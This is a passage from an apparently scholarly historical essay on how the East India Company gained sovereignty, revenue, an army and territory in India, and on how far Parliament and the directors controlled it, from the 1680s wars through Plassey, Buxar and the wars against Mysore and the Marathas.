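Records also partly show whether Parliament had little reason to act. Historians can trace loans and marriages and count the members who held Company stock. Open's *The First Predator*, an essay by Dalrymple, puts these stockholders at nearly a quarter of those who voted to treat the revenue of Bengal as the Company's property. Such evidence cannot establish how much self-interest it takes to make a legislature useless as a check. Burke thought the Commons was badly compromised, but the same Commons passed Fox's bill.

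The timing of Parliament's interventions fits the third step, in 1783 as well as in 1773 and 1858. By 1783 unpaid customs duties had cost the Treasury a million pounds, and bills for about four million more were falling due, which the Company could not accept without the Treasury's consent. Burke warned that if the Company failed, it would drag down Britain's public credit. But timing does not prove motive, and Burke's speech is mostly about Indians. A defender of the hopeful reading can accept all of the third step, since states usually act when their interests are at stake, and a check can work even if the motive is selfish. But Indians could suffer a great deal before anyone in London felt the effects, as they had in the Bengal famine.

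Britain held the Company's conquests until 1947. The disagreement is over whether that counts as a failure of control. If control means that the state mastered the corporation, Parliament can have succeeded even if all four steps are true. If it means preventing the conquest, or giving Indians back their governments, Parliament failed and for the most part never tried. Burke judged control by whether it protected the governed. He told the Commons that Parliament held its authority in trust, as the Company did, and that "the use we make of the resumed power" would justify or condemn Parliament for taking the power back.

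## Whether the Company was a single agent separate from the British state

Burke and Dalrymple disagree about how well Parliament restrained the East India Company, but both describe the Company and the state as separate, with one having to control the other. A third view holds that the two were less distinct, because seventeenth-century England had no state in the modern sense, with a monopoly on lawful force, and the Company was one of many bodies that governed people. Scholars of the Company's business add that its directors could not reliably control the men who acted in its name, so "the Company" may have been several agents with different aims.

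### A government before it had an empire

The historian Philip Stern argues in *The Company-State* (2011) that the Company had been governing long before it won the battle of Plassey in 1757. It collected taxes, looked after public health, planted colonies and made war. In the older account, it was a trading firm that became a government almost by accident after Plassey. In a review of Stern's book, Peers (2012) stresses its comparison of the Company with other English corporations, such as towns, universities and guilds, which also exercised authority over their members. Stern likens the Company's governors to lords of the manor, who could sell land, hold courts and levy fines. In 1687 the Company gave Madras a town corporation modelled on Plymouth's, with a mayor and twelve aldermen, who soon resented the governor's authority. Company officials ruled on who could carry an umbrella in Madras,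 and the Company put people to death on St Helena, its island in the South Atlantic.

In 1689 the Company's directors told the council at Bombay to care about revenue as much as trade, because revenue "must make us a nation in India" (letter quoted in Swati Srivastava, *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, 2022). Without it, they wrote, they were only a large number of unlicensed traders who shared a royal charter. A few years earlier they had held that the authority of Crown and Parliament stopped at the borders of England, Wales and Berwick-upon-Tweed. They also told their agents to obtain Mughal trading permits in the Company's name rather than the English nation's.

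These claims went well beyond the Company's power to enforce them. To stop an unlicensed trader named Thomas Sandys in 1682, it had the Admiralty hold his ship on the Thames and then took him to court. It won, but the judges' reasoning favoured the king, who they said had "the sole power of this trade, as of war and peace". It lost its war against the Mughals. Peers writes that fighting off pirates and rivals at sea soon exhausted the Company's resources, and that it had to give up some of its independence when it turned to the Admiralty for help.

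Stern and Srivastava describe this arrangement as "layered" sovereignty, in which several bodies held powers of government with no settled ranking among them. The Company answered to the Crown in London, governed its own settlements, and deferred to the Mughal emperor in India. If the ranking was unsettled, it makes little sense to ask whether the state controlled the Company in 1690. But the idea fits practice better than it fits the charters. Srivastava follows Stern in saying that neither Crown nor Parliament could simply revoke the Company's powers, yet the charters let the Crown end or overrule them. The only unsettled question was whether the Crown could do so from six months' sail away.

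Stern's evidence seriously weakens one version of the pessimistic reading, in which a harmless firm came to govern without anyone intending it. Some directors wanted revenue, territory and an army seventy years before the Company had much of any of them.

### What the minutes say about sovereignty

Srivastava searched the minutes of 16,740 meetings of the Company's directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795 to find out whether the Company thought of itself as a sovereign. The directors met three times a week, and the shareholders at least once a quarter. According to her online appendix, she photographed the first 14,400 sets of minutes, up to 1780, at the British Library. The pandemic then prevented travel, so she took the other 2,340 from a commercial digital archive.

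Software could not read the handwriting, so she read the records herself and transcribed the relevant passages by hand. She skimmed the 14,400, often using the Company clerks' indexes to find entries on people such as Clive, institutions such as the House of Commons, and charter negotiations. She read the minutes of 600 special shareholder sessions in full. The Company's bylaws required shareholders to approve every charter and change of policy, so any bargaining over its powers should have come up at these sessions. There were 812 of them up to 1780, and she left out the 212 that held elections. She also looked closely at the months before charter renewals, the Acts of 1773 and 1784, and the impeachment of Warren Hastings.

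The directors seldom used the word "sovereignty". Srivastava concluded from the 600 sessions that they framed their claims as "rights", and she then searched the larger set for that word. She counted how often Company sovereignty, in this broad sense, was on the agenda from 1750 to 1775. The count rises around peace agreements with the French and Dutch companies and again after 1765, when the Company took over Bengal's revenue. It is highest in 1773, the year of the Regulating Act.

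Srivastava's main finding is that the Company presented its powers as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament until it conquered Bengal, and then began to claim them as its own. In 1698, petitioning against a rival company, the directors spoke of their "rights, privileges, and inheritances". When they petitioned against Lord North's plans in the early 1770s, they spoke of "sacred rights" and no longer mentioned privileges or inheritances. They fought hardest to keep the power to appoint officials in India, which they called "their undoubted legal right". Srivastava attributes the change to war, which she says "awakens sovereigns". Each peace negotiation forced the Company to say what it ruled and by what right, and in time its leaders came to believe their own answers. Parliament responded in 1773 by resolving that the Company's territory and its "military and civil powers" belonged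 by right to the state.

The wording did change, but Srivastava reads a lot into it. The directors' protest also invoked "the Law of the Land, and the public faith of the Nation". A landowner whose estate Parliament wanted to confiscate could have said the same. The directors were demanding that Parliament honour its own grants, which falls short of claiming to need no grant. The old vocabulary also survived. When the directors petitioned against Fox's bill in 1783, they complained of losing their "rights and privileges". The count of agenda items cannot settle the matter, because it shows when the subject came up, not what the directors claimed, and because Srivastava had already chosen "rights" as the word to look for.

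Her best evidence comes from Hastings, whose words Burke read aloud at the impeachment. Hastings had said that the Company's rights over Benares, a territory up the Ganges from Bengal, came from "the law, custom, and usage of the Mogul empire" and not from any Act of Parliament. He was still tracing his authority to another sovereign rather than to the Company itself, though by the 1780s the Mughal emperor was in no position to withdraw it.

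The minutes are also limited as evidence because they record decisions, letters, petitions and payments, but not what was said in debates. Srivastava partly made up for this by following contested votes, written dissents and the length of special sessions. The directors also knew that others might read what they wrote down. In January 1788 they refused to give Hastings's prosecutors the papers of their Secret Committee, and their minutes barely mention his trial. One reason Srivastava offers is that the directors may have kept any plan for Hastings's defence out of the minutes because the prosecutors and the ministers on the Board of Control could see them. The minutes are good evidence of what the Company's leaders were prepared to claim in London, but much weaker evidence of what its officials were doing in Calcutta.

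### Directors and their servants

Economists call the directors' difficulty a principal-agent problem, in which a principal hires an agent to act for him but cannot watch what the agent does. The Company's case was extreme. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, point out that letters were so slow that years could pass before the directors punished a man for misconduct. The directors also got most of their information about employees' conduct from the employees themselves.

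The Company paid badly; in the mid-eighteenth century a new clerk, or "writer", earned about £5 a year. Men went to India because the directors let them trade there on their own account. Between 1667 and 1679 the Company withdrew from the "country trade", the buying and selling of goods between Asian ports, and left it to individuals. It also gave ships' officers generous cargo space on voyages between those ports, partly to attract recruits, since 15 to 20 per cent of its sailors died each season.

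Captains were supposed to load and come home, but many spent months going from port to port, trading for themselves in ships the Company had hired. The shipowners charged the Company for every late return, and these charges may have consumed as much as 36 per cent of a season's profits. The directors tried making men swear oaths and post bonds of £500 or £1,000. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682 and later a private trader himself, wrote that men's "own consciences" should "be the judge" of how they had kept the oath.

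Erikson and Bearman reconstructed the routes of 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to see how this affected the Company's trade. They found that the captains' detours connected largely separate regional markets, and that by the mid-eighteenth century the Company had a dense trading network that its directors had never planned. The Dutch company kept tighter control through a headquarters at Batavia, now Jakarta, and failed to develop a direct trade with China. Erikson and Bearman thought it unlikely that the English directors had been lax on purpose, since the directors' letters are full of demands for "quick despatch" and complaints about missed seasons.

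Hejeebu (2005), in *Contract Enforcement in the English East India Company*, is more impressed by the directors' methods. She argues that private trade and the threat of dismissal made the Company's contracts work, while salaries and bonds did little. Officials made their fortunes by trading privately with the help of the Company's resources, so a dismissed official lost far more than his pay. She and Pablo Casas-Arce develop the idea further in *Job design and the benefits of private trade* (2004), arguing that where people care about their reputations, giving them discretion can motivate them and keep less able candidates away. The directors carried out the threat in 1732, when they dismissed the entire council of Bengal.

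The two accounts are compatible up to a point, since Erikson and Bearman studied ships' captains and Hejeebu is concerned with the Company's servants more generally. The threat of dismissal kept clerks honest about cotton, but it could not deter an official who stood to gain more from a coup than he would lose in future income. An official who expected to make £2,000 a year for another ten years would lose about £20,000 if dismissed, so he had reason to obey any order that cost him less than that. After Plassey, Robert Clive received £234,000 from the nawab he had just installed. No career in private trade was likely to be worth as much, and a man who had made that kind of money could go home before the directors had even heard how he made it.

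Private trade also gave officials a reason to interfere in politics. P. J. Marshall and other historians have studied how it strengthened the British position in Asia. In Erikson and Bearman's summary of the standard account, English residents trying to avoid local taxes drew first the Company and then the British government into Indian politics, and neither could withdraw. In Bengal the Company's own goods passed free of customs duty, and its servants claimed the same exemption for their private goods. When the Nawab Mir Kasim tried to reform the system in the early 1760s, the council in Calcutta fought him over it.

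It is harder to say what the directors themselves wanted. Parker (1977), in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*, states that for a century and a half they had "steadfastly resisted" any move by their servants to acquire territory. The letter of 1689 and the war with the Mughals show that this is too sweeping, though it is a fair description of the decades before Plassey. Parker studied all 138 men who served as directors in his period and found several interest groups among them. Merchants and financiers from the City of London had dominated the board, but after Plassey they had to share it with men who had returned from India, often still loyal to friends they had made there. Shipowners formed another bloc, and ministers had their own supporters. A policy set by the directors might therefore reflect the views of whichever group had won the last election.

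An official who disliked an order could also reinterpret it to avoid obeying. The directors had told Hastings to keep out of disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning the Indian states. In June 1784 he justified intervening at Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor was not such a power, because a power had to have some permanence and the emperor's authority was "a splendid bubble". Srivastava found that in the same period the directors let Hastings decide which posts in India to cut, because they could not find out what the posts were worth.

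### Clive's instructions

The conquest of Bengal is the most famous supposed case of disobedience, but the dates show that London could not have given the orders Clive is said to have disobeyed. In a popular version of the story, the Company sent him to set up a modest trading post and stay out of local politics, and he overthrew the government instead. Readers can check the timing against the expedition's letters and ships' logs, printed in Hill's *Bengal in 1756-1757* (1905).

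The Nawab Siraj-ud-Daulah captured Calcutta on 20 June 1756. The surviving officials fled down the river to Fulta and sent one of them, Charles Manningham, to ask Madras for help with "the re-establishment of our Settlement in Calcutta". They did not write to the directors until 17 September. Even if they had written on the day the city fell, and each letter had taken only six months, the reply would have reached Bengal in the week of the battle of Plassey, which was fought on 23 June 1757. *Bengal in 1756-57* includes a letter of 29 August from the council of the French settlement at Chandernagore, a few miles upriver from Calcutta, passing on a prediction that the English would do nothing until they had orders from Europe.

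Clive's orders came from the Company's council at Madras. In its letter of 13 October 1756, the council sought not just the recovery of a trading post but the full restoration of the Company's privileges in Bengal and compensation for its losses. It also recommended allying with anyone in the province who resented the nawab's rule or had a claim to his throne. Clive was following that advice when he conspired with Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's commanders. But he defied the council by keeping its soldiers in Bengal when it wanted them back quickly because it expected a French attack.

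Plassey is a poor example of officials ignoring the directors' orders against expansion, because the directors, who would probably have preferred a quiet settlement, had no chance to ask for one. They are responsible for what they did once they knew. They made Clive governor of Bengal and sent him back for a second term in 1765, the year he wrote that "We must indeed become the Nabobs ourselves in Fact, if not in Name". Srivastava records that in 1767 they were arguing that the British public had no claim to a share of Bengal's revenue. Because the Company kept the proceeds, it is hard to treat the conquest as the private misconduct of a few employees.

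### The king's ships and regiments

Dalrymple wrote in *The Anarchy* that "a dangerously unregulated private company", not the British government, seized large parts of India in the eighteenth century. Robins likewise describes a corporation that conquered nations "with its private army". Both are right that Company servants decided to overthrow the Nawab of Bengal and that the Company paid most of the troops at Plassey, but those troops could not have got there without the Royal Navy.

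Rear-Admiral Charles Watson, who commanded the king's squadron in Indian waters, carried the expedition to Bengal. In a letter of 25 August 1756 in *Bengal in 1756-57*, he advised the Madras council to wait until late September, because if the ships sailed at once into the rainy season, a third of the men would fall sick before they could be of any use. His ships carried companies of the 39th Foot, the first royal regiment to serve in India. After the squadron's guns had helped to retake Calcutta in January 1757, Watson put one of the king's officers in charge of the fort. Clive insisted that the command was his, and Watson threatened to fire on him. They settled the dispute by having Watson come ashore, take the keys and hand them to the Company's officials. His ships then helped to capture Chandernagore from the French, and Watson signed the treaty with Mir Jafar alongside Clive and the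 Calcutta council. A king's admiral had joined the plot without authorisation from London.

The government's own lawyers found the position confusing. When they decided how to divide the spoils in 1757, their advice implied that the king and the Company had been fighting two separate wars at the same time, according to Srivastava. In 1759 Clive wrote to William Pitt, the minister running the war with France, suggesting that the nation take over Bengal because it was too large for a trading company, but Pitt did not take up the offer. Ten years later the Crown asked for its naval commander to have a vote on the Company's councils in India. The directors refused him a general vote but allowed him a share in decisions about war and peace when the king's forces were involved.

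Ministers had more say over the Company after 1784, through the Board of Control. King's regiments fought in the wars against Mysore and the Marathas, and Arthur Wellesley, later Duke of Wellington, was an officer in the King's army when he beat a Maratha army at Assaye in 1803. Robins himself describes the later Company as "the profit-making agent of the British Crown". Since the Company acquired most of its territory after 1784, Dalrymple's description fits the conquest of Bengal much better than the conquest of India as a whole.

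Whether the Company was an agent separate from the British state therefore depends on the decade. In 1757 the men who needed restraining were Clive, his colleagues in Calcutta and a British admiral. Their own superiors, the directors and the Admiralty, were the first who failed to restrain them, and Parliament had not tried. By 1800 the ministers whose job was to restrain the Company were also helping to direct it, so its later wars are weak evidence on whether the corporation escaped the state or was held back by it.

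The end of Hastings's trial gives an idea of how much power the directors had lost to the Board of Control. When the Lords acquitted him in 1795, the directors declared that his actions in India had been "the public acts of the Company's Government". They voted to pay his legal costs and give him a pension of £5,000 a year. Srivastava notes that the Board cut the pension to £4,000 and refused to let the directors pay the costs.

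## How the Company gained an army, taxes and territory in India

The Company's first attempt to win power in India by force, the war of 1686 to 1690, ended with an apology to the Mughal emperor. In 1757 it overthrew the ruler of Bengal, the empire's richest province, with about 3,000 men. Indian armies were much larger than the Company's both times, but in the decades between, the empire had broken up, the Company had learned to drill Indian soldiers, and some powerful people in Bengal had come to prefer it to their own ruler.

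### The war the Company lost

The quarrel was over customs duties and forts. The historian Bruce Lenman explains in History Today that the directors under Sir Josiah Child had decided to trade from fortified ports that the Company alone would govern. Such ports threatened the Mughal governors' customs revenue and authority. Ten ships left England for Bengal with six companies of infantry, but three never arrived. The expedition had orders to seize Chittagong, a port in the east of the province, and then attack Dacca, the regional capital.

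Job Charnock, the Company's chief agent in Bengal, fought at the river town of Hugli. He drove out the Mughal forces in October 1686, then stopped to negotiate, well within reach of the viceroy's cavalry. His infantry could not hold off a charge because they carried matchlocks, muskets fired with a smouldering cord, which took so long to reload that pikemen had to protect the musketeers. Effective bayonets, which let musketeers defend themselves, came only in the 1690s. Charnock retreated to the island of Hijli, where fever killed most of his remaining men, and the Company eventually evacuated its people from Bengal to Madras.

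On the west coast, John Child, the governor of Bombay and no relation of Sir Josiah, seized grain on its way to a Mughal army. Sidi Yakut Khan, a naval commander of East African descent who held a Mughal rank, invaded Bombay in February 1689. Hunt and Stern (2021) estimate in *Bombay*, a history of the early settlement, that he brought about 14,000 men, while Lenman estimates 20,000. He soon held everything except the castle and a strip of land beside it. The English had left a hill overlooking the castle undefended, and he bombarded them from it for months. At least 113 men of the garrison deserted to him.

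Lenman says the siege was not particularly bloody and counts 104 dead on the Company's side. Hunt and Stern cite a contemporary, Alexander Hamilton, who wrote that no more than sixty of the 700 or 800 English inhabitants were left. Plague broke out in the crowded castle and probably explains most of the difference, since Lenman's figure seems to cover only deaths in the fighting. Either way, the Company had nearly lost one of its two main settlements in India.

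In February 1690 the emperor Aurangzeb let the Company trade again in return for an admission of guilt, a fine of 150,000 rupees (about £15,000) and the removal of John Child. Lenman compares the Company, as Aurangzeb saw it, to a flea on an elephant. Aurangzeb could probably have expelled the English for good, but he had little reason to. He was busy with a war in the south, and their trade brought in customs revenue. They were also hard to hurt at sea, where their ships had blockaded Bengal and interfered with pilgrims sailing to Mecca.

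After the war, the Company's critics in London sensibly argued that the English should give up their forts and trade under the protection of Asian rulers, as Indian merchants did. But the Company used the cost of those forts to justify its monopoly, so its leaders played down the disaster, and few survivors were left to contradict them. On the few small islands of Bombay, the Company was already taxing the people it governed to pay for soldiers. It built more fortifications there and made the inhabitants help pay through rents, customs and other taxes. By about 1710 it had some 1,200 soldiers at Bombay, in a population of 10,000 to 16,000. It later let the townsmen pay money instead of serving in the militia, and used the money to hire another company of professional soldiers.

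### What had changed by 1756

The Mughal empire broke up after Aurangzeb's death in 1707, leaving rich provinces beside poorer but better-armed neighbours. The economic historian Tirthankar Roy (2010) distinguishes states ruled by noblemen from states ruled by commanders in *Rethinking the Origins of British India*. The noblemen were former Mughal governors in Bengal, Awadh and Hyderabad, where the emperor's name still carried authority and bankers would lend. The commanders, such as the Marathas and later the rulers of Mysore, mostly came from drier country that yielded less tax. They sent armies into the richer provinces to demand protection money, and the rulers there paid, schemed or hired someone else to defend them.

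Roy calls this a market for protection. In 1742 a Maratha army that he puts at 80,000 men entered Bengal, whose nawab had about 25,000 and had to press landlords into service. To a ruler in this position, a new military power on the coast was a possible protector, though it might also be a threat. The rulers had no obvious duty to defend one another against the English, and most had more urgent enemies. In 1761 an alliance of Afghans and north Indian rulers defeated the Marathas, until then among the main contenders for northern India, at Panipat, near Delhi. The defeat weakened the Marathas while the Company was securing Bengal.

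The Company built its army to fight the French. From the 1740s, wars between Britain and France spread to southern India, where the two countries' companies backed rival Indian claimants. Joseph-François Dupleix, the French governor, saw that Indian infantry trained in European drill could fight as well as Europeans and cost much less. The English copied him and raised companies of these soldiers, called sepoys, at Madras. Some of them went to Bengal with Clive in 1756. They had flintlock muskets and bayonets, which Charnock's men had lacked, and light field guns that could fire grapeshot at charging cavalry.

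After the French defeat at Wandewash, in southern India, in 1760, Indian rulers could still hire French officers, but they could no longer count on a French company strong enough to balance the English one.

### Plassey

Bengal's rulers depended on bankers, above all the Jagat Seths, a family that lent to the government and handled much of its revenue. Thomas Gidney, reviewing Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* for LSE, describes them as kingmakers who instigated the plot to replace Siraj-ud-Daulah, the young nawab who had captured Calcutta. The Company had troops in Bengal and its own grievance against him, and Mir Jafar, one of his commanders, was willing to take the throne.

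The armies met at Plassey on 23 June 1757. The nawab had about 50,000 men by Roy's figures and Clive about 3,000, of whom perhaps 900 were Europeans. After an exchange of artillery fire, rain soaked much of the nawab's gunpowder, but the English kept theirs dry. One of the nawab's loyal commanders died leading an attack. Mir Jafar and the other conspirators, who commanded most of the army, did not join the fighting. Fewer than twenty Englishmen died in the battle. The nawab fled, and Mir Jafar's son had him killed a few days later.

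Roy quotes the Indian historian K. M. Panikkar, who called Plassey "a transaction, not a battle". This is slightly unfair to the men who fought, but it explains why the nawab did not stop the Company. He had plenty of soldiers but could not trust their commanders.

The bankers' share in the transaction is harder to measure. According to the Lowy Institute review, they paid the Company more than £4 million to remove the nawab. That would exceed a year's revenue from Bengal, Bihar and Orissa, which Roy puts at £2.6 million in 1764. Mir Jafar also promised enormous payments to the Company and its officials in the treaty he signed before the battle, and he had to find the money in Bengal. The Jagat Seths seem more likely to have arranged the deal than to have paid for the coup with their own funds. They and the other conspirators expected to replace the nawab, as people in Bengal had done before,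 and had no obvious reason in 1757 to think they were choosing a foreign government.

### Buxar and the diwani

Mir Jafar could not keep up the payments. In 1760 the Company's officials replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Kasim, who gave them the revenue of three districts and then tried to make himself independent. He trained infantry in the European manner and reorganised the province's finances. A quarrel over Company servants' private trade led to war in 1763. Mir Kasim lost a series of battles and fled west to Awadh.

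There he found allies in Shuja-ud-Daula, the ruler of Awadh, and the Mughal emperor, Shah Alam II. Later historians have wondered why Indian rulers failed to form coalitions of this kind. *Armies of the East India Company*, from the National Army Museum, says that about 7,000 Company troops defeated an allied army of nearly 40,000 at Buxar, on the Ganges, in October 1764. The allies had also drawn on European methods. Roy records that Shuja-ud-Daula paid his European commanders 300 to 1,000 rupees a month for the campaign, when an ordinary Indian foot soldier earned less than ten. But the three allies were divided. Mir Kasim wanted Bengal back, Shuja-ud-Daula had taken Mir Kasim's money and then fallen out with him, and the emperor was ready to deal with whoever won.

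Buxar is much better evidence of the Company's military strength than Plassey, because at Buxar its enemies mostly stayed and fought. The victory also left Awadh open to conquest, but Clive returned it to Shuja-ud-Daula for 5 million rupees and a defensive alliance. He preferred a dependent neighbour who would pay for protection to a long frontier that the Company would have to defend itself.

In August 1765 the emperor granted the Company the diwani, the right to collect the revenue of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. He was living at Allahabad under the Company's protection and received no income from those provinces. In return for the grant the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, a reasonable bargain for a ruler who had no army to enforce his right to the revenue. The Company stopped paying a few years later, after he had moved to Delhi with Maratha help.

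After the grant, the Company controlled both Bengal's revenue and its strongest army. The Mughals had traditionally kept the offices separate to prevent this. The nawab remained governor in name and lived on an allowance.

Clive told the directors in a letter of 30 September 1765 that he expected revenue of about 25 million rupees in the coming year. He wrote that the Company's civil and military costs in peacetime would never exceed 6 million, and that the nawab would get 4.2 million and the emperor 2.6 million. That left a "clear gain" of 12.2 million rupees, or £1,650,900. Clive was badly wrong about the costs because he assumed that the army would stay small.

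### How taxes became soldiers

Most Indian states of the time were also trying to use taxes to raise armies and armies to gain more taxes. Roy estimates that the Peshwa, the head of the Maratha confederacy, spent about 80 per cent of his revenue on his army around 1780. The Company's three presidencies spent an average of 81 per cent in 1796–97. The Company's income grew while its rivals' shrank, and it won without devoting a larger share of its income to war than they did. By Roy's figures, the revenue of British India rose from about £3 million in the 1760s to £8 million in 1800 and £13 million in 1818. The Peshwa's revenue fell from £4 million in 1764, when it was larger than the Company's, to £1.6 million just before the Company annexed his lands in 1818.

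In the simplest version of the cycle, Bengal's taxes paid for sepoys. Their presence made landlords pay, and they deterred or defeated rival armies. Victory brought new districts or tribute, which let the Company hire more sepoys. The Bengal accounts show how much military force this could produce, but Roy's tables do not list the province's military costs separately, so the following calculation uses the average for all three presidencies.

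- **Revenue.** Bengal yielded £5.8 million in 1795.
- **Military cost.** At 81 per cent, the army took about £4.7 million.
- **Surplus.** About £1.1 million remained, out of which the Company still had to pay for civil government and interest on its debts.
- **Troops.** Around 1800 the Company had revenue of about £8 million. If it spent 81 per cent of that on an army of roughly 154,500 men, each soldier cost about £42 a year. At that price £4.7 million would support about 112,000 men.

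The Bengal army had 64,000 men in 1805, so on these rough figures Bengal could pay for its own army and a good part of the forces at Madras and Bombay, which it did subsidise. A foot soldier's basic pay was only a small part of the £42. Maratha household infantry earned 8 rupees a month in 1800, or about £10 a year, and sepoys' wages were probably of the same order. The rest went on officers, European regiments, cavalry, guns, transport and other military expenses.

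Clive forecast that civil and military costs together would take less than a quarter of the revenue. Thirty years later the army alone took four-fifths, using up most of the profit he had promised the shareholders.

Even this did not cover the cost of the wars, so the Company borrowed. Its interest-bearing debt rose from 120 per cent of annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300 per cent in 1809. It raised about 90 per cent of its war finance in India, where credit cost roughly twice as much as in England. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* argues that Indian credit built the Company's empire, and these figures support that view. Roy warns against treating the bankers' support as the original cause, since they lent most readily to governments that looked able to repay. In the 1760s the Maratha Peshwa spent about a third of his net income on his debts, while the Company's interest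 payments fell from nearly 20 per cent of its revenue to 12 per cent in the decade of the last Maratha war.

Bengal's fertile land produced unusually high tax revenue. The Company collected £52 a square mile there in 1795, compared with £33 for the Peshwa's territory in 1800 and about £14 for what remained of Mysore in 1799. A government that collects more from each square mile also spends less on policing the land and collecting the tax. But the nawabs had held the same land and lost it, so Roy gives equal weight to how the Company dealt with landlords.

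In most Indian states, a ruler who needed soldiers gave a commander or landlord the right to collect taxes in return for military service. Each war therefore gave more of the revenue to armed men whom the ruler could not easily dismiss. Tipu Sultan of Mysore tried to reverse this with detailed regulations, including a warning to revenue officers that God had declared the liar a companion of Satan. Roy thinks the regulations had little effect because they were addressed to hereditary village officials whom Tipu could not remove.

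The Company made the landlords' position a form of property that it could sell. In the 1770s, its officials in Bengal concluded that landlords were likely to pay only if they feared losing their lands. In 1793 Lord Cornwallis, the governor-general, fixed the land tax permanently and confirmed the landlords as owners, but if one fell behind, the government auctioned his estate. By one estimate, up to a third of their land went to auction over the next three decades. Landlords who defaulted now faced courts and auctions as well as the sepoys, and the buyers had good reason to support the government that had sold them the estates. The cultivators had no say in either arrangement and often bore the cost.

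### Alliances that paid for the army

Indian rulers who were not at war with the Company could also end up paying for its soldiers. In a subsidiary alliance, a ruler paid for Company troops to defend him and gave up an independent foreign policy. The troops lived in or near his territory and took orders from the Company. These arrangements began in Awadh after Buxar, and Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, extended them to Hyderabad and the Peshwa.

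According to Ingram (1973), in *The role of the Indian Army*, the Company's largest army was usually in Awadh, where the ruler paid for it. Ingram thinks the main advantage of such alliances was that they let the Company keep more and more troops at other people's expense. Roy calculates that Awadh paid the Company about 74 per cent of its revenue for defence between 1786 and 1792. This left the ruler little money for his own troops, so he depended even more on the Company's.

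A ruler could have good reasons to sign a treaty with the Company. If his neighbours raided him every few years, disciplined infantry was worth paying for, and refusing might mean losing his throne at once. But the arrangement was hard to leave. If he fell behind on payments, the Company could ask for land instead of cash, and in 1801 it took about half of Awadh this way. If he raised an army to resist, he would break the treaty and first have to fight the troops already stationed in his country. Burke had described the debts and the Residents in 1783, before Wellesley made the method a regular means of expansion.

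The arrangement also made the Company harder for rulers outside it to resist. By the end of the 1790s, Awadh and Hyderabad were helping to fund the army that Mysore and the Marathas faced. Each ruler who joined made it riskier for the next to refuse.

### The size of the army

Historians count the Company's soldiers in different ways, and some figures mix the size of a force at one battle with that of the whole army across the subcontinent. The numbers below give a fair idea of how the army grew.

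| Year | Soldiers | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1757 | 3,000 | Clive's force at Plassey |
| 1763 | 18,230 | The armies of the three presidencies |
| 1778 | 81,019 | Indian and European soldiers, including the king's |
| 1805 | 154,500 | The armies of the three presidencies |
| 1808 | 153,000 | The Company's standing army |
| 1844 | 250,030 | The armies of the three presidencies |

The totals for 1763 and 1805 are sums of the separate presidency figures in *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia entry. Those for 1757 and 1808 come from Roy, who took the second from a parliamentary report. The 1805 and 1808 totals are close, which makes both more credible. The National Army Museum gives 250,000 for the early nineteenth century, which fits the 1840s much better than the 1800s. Roy's figure for 1832 is 130,000, well below the 200,000 that another historian gives for 1824, but the two historians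 probably counted different categories of troops.

Dalrymple's claim that the Company's army was twice the size of Britain's in 1803 depends on his count of about 200,000 men. The parliamentary figure for 1808 is 154,500, nearly a quarter lower, and an army of that size would be twice Britain's only if Britain's had about 77,000 men. The British army grew from around 40,000 men in 1793 to about 250,000 in 1813, but shrank during the short peace of 1802–03. The claim may be close to the truth for that period if Dalrymple's higher count is right. It is wrong for the later years of the war with Napoleon, when Britain's army was clearly larger. It is safer to say that the Company's army was comparable to that of a major European state.

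About five in every six soldiers in the 1778 return were Indian. A Company officer quoted in *The Company's Sword* (2022) said that British power had to be "maintained as it was acquired, by the sword only", but the Company relied mainly on its Indian subjects to do the fighting. They had practical reasons to serve, since the Company offered regular pay and, by the early nineteenth century, pensions or land for long service. Haidar Ali, who ruled Mysore from 1761, paid his cavalry fixed wages, but when money was short he cut the days they served and expected plunder to make up the difference. A soldier choosing between the two might well have preferred the Company, and serving a foreign ruler was not new in Mughal India.

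### Defeats by the Marathas and Mysore

In the late 1770s two Indian powers beat the Company badly within two years. The Company's government at Bombay had taken sides in a dispute over who should be Peshwa. In the winter of 1778–79 it sent an army inland to install its candidate at Poona, the Maratha capital. The army had several thousand soldiers, 19,000 bullocks and a commander in poor health. Maratha horsemen burned the fodder ahead of it and cut off its supplies. The army turned back, and the Marathas surrounded it at Wadgaon in January 1779. The officers in charge signed an agreement to return the territory Bombay had recently taken, and the Marathas let the troops go. Bombay's superiors in Calcutta repudiated the agreement and continued the war.

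The following year Haidar Ali invaded the Carnatic, the country around Madras, with about 45,000 regulars and 40,000 irregulars by Roy's figures. On 10 September 1780, at Pollilur, he and his son Tipu trapped a Company detachment of nearly 4,000 men under Colonel William Baillie, who was trying to join the main army. Mysore's rockets and artillery blew up Baillie's ammunition carts, and its cavalry broke his square. Almost the whole force was killed or captured. Hector Munro, the victor of Buxar, was a few miles away with the main army. He retreated to Madras and left his heavy guns behind.

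At this point the Company was at war with the Marathas and Mysore, and Hyderabad had allied with them. The Lowy Institute review, following Dalrymple, says that the Company would have been completely defeated if the alliance had held. It might at least have lost Madras. Hastings broke up the alliance by returning a disputed district to Hyderabad, paying the Maratha ruler of Nagpur to leave Bengal alone, and making peace with the other Marathas in 1782. He also sent money and troops from Bengal to Madras. The presidencies burdened the Company when they started separate wars, but they also helped it survive, because an enemy could destroy one presidency's army without touching another's revenue. In 1784 the Company and Mysore each gave back what they had taken.

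Neither power had a source of money like Bengal to pay for the next war. Cornwallis attacked Mysore in 1790 with the Marathas and Hyderabad as allies, and two years later Tipu gave up half of his territory. In 1799 the Company stormed his capital, Seringapatam, and killed him. It put a child from the former royal family on the throne of a smaller Mysore, under a subsidiary treaty. Roy estimates that the revenue of Tipu's state had reached £2.8 million in 1792, and that the restored kingdom had about £400,000.

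The Marathas then had no strong ally left, and they were fighting one another. Holkar, a rival chief, drove the Peshwa out of Poona in 1802, and the Peshwa signed a subsidiary treaty with the Company to get it back. Two other chiefs, Sindhia and the ruler of Nagpur, went to war with the Company in 1803. The British feared Sindhia's infantry, which French officers had drilled. But the Company offered terms to his European officers, many of whom left at the start of the war, and his army lost at Assaye and outside Delhi. Holkar did not fight the British until 1804, after the others had made peace. A last war in 1817–18 ended the Peshwa's rule. The Company then had no rival in India outside the Punjab, which it annexed in 1849.

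### Why historians disagree about the outcome

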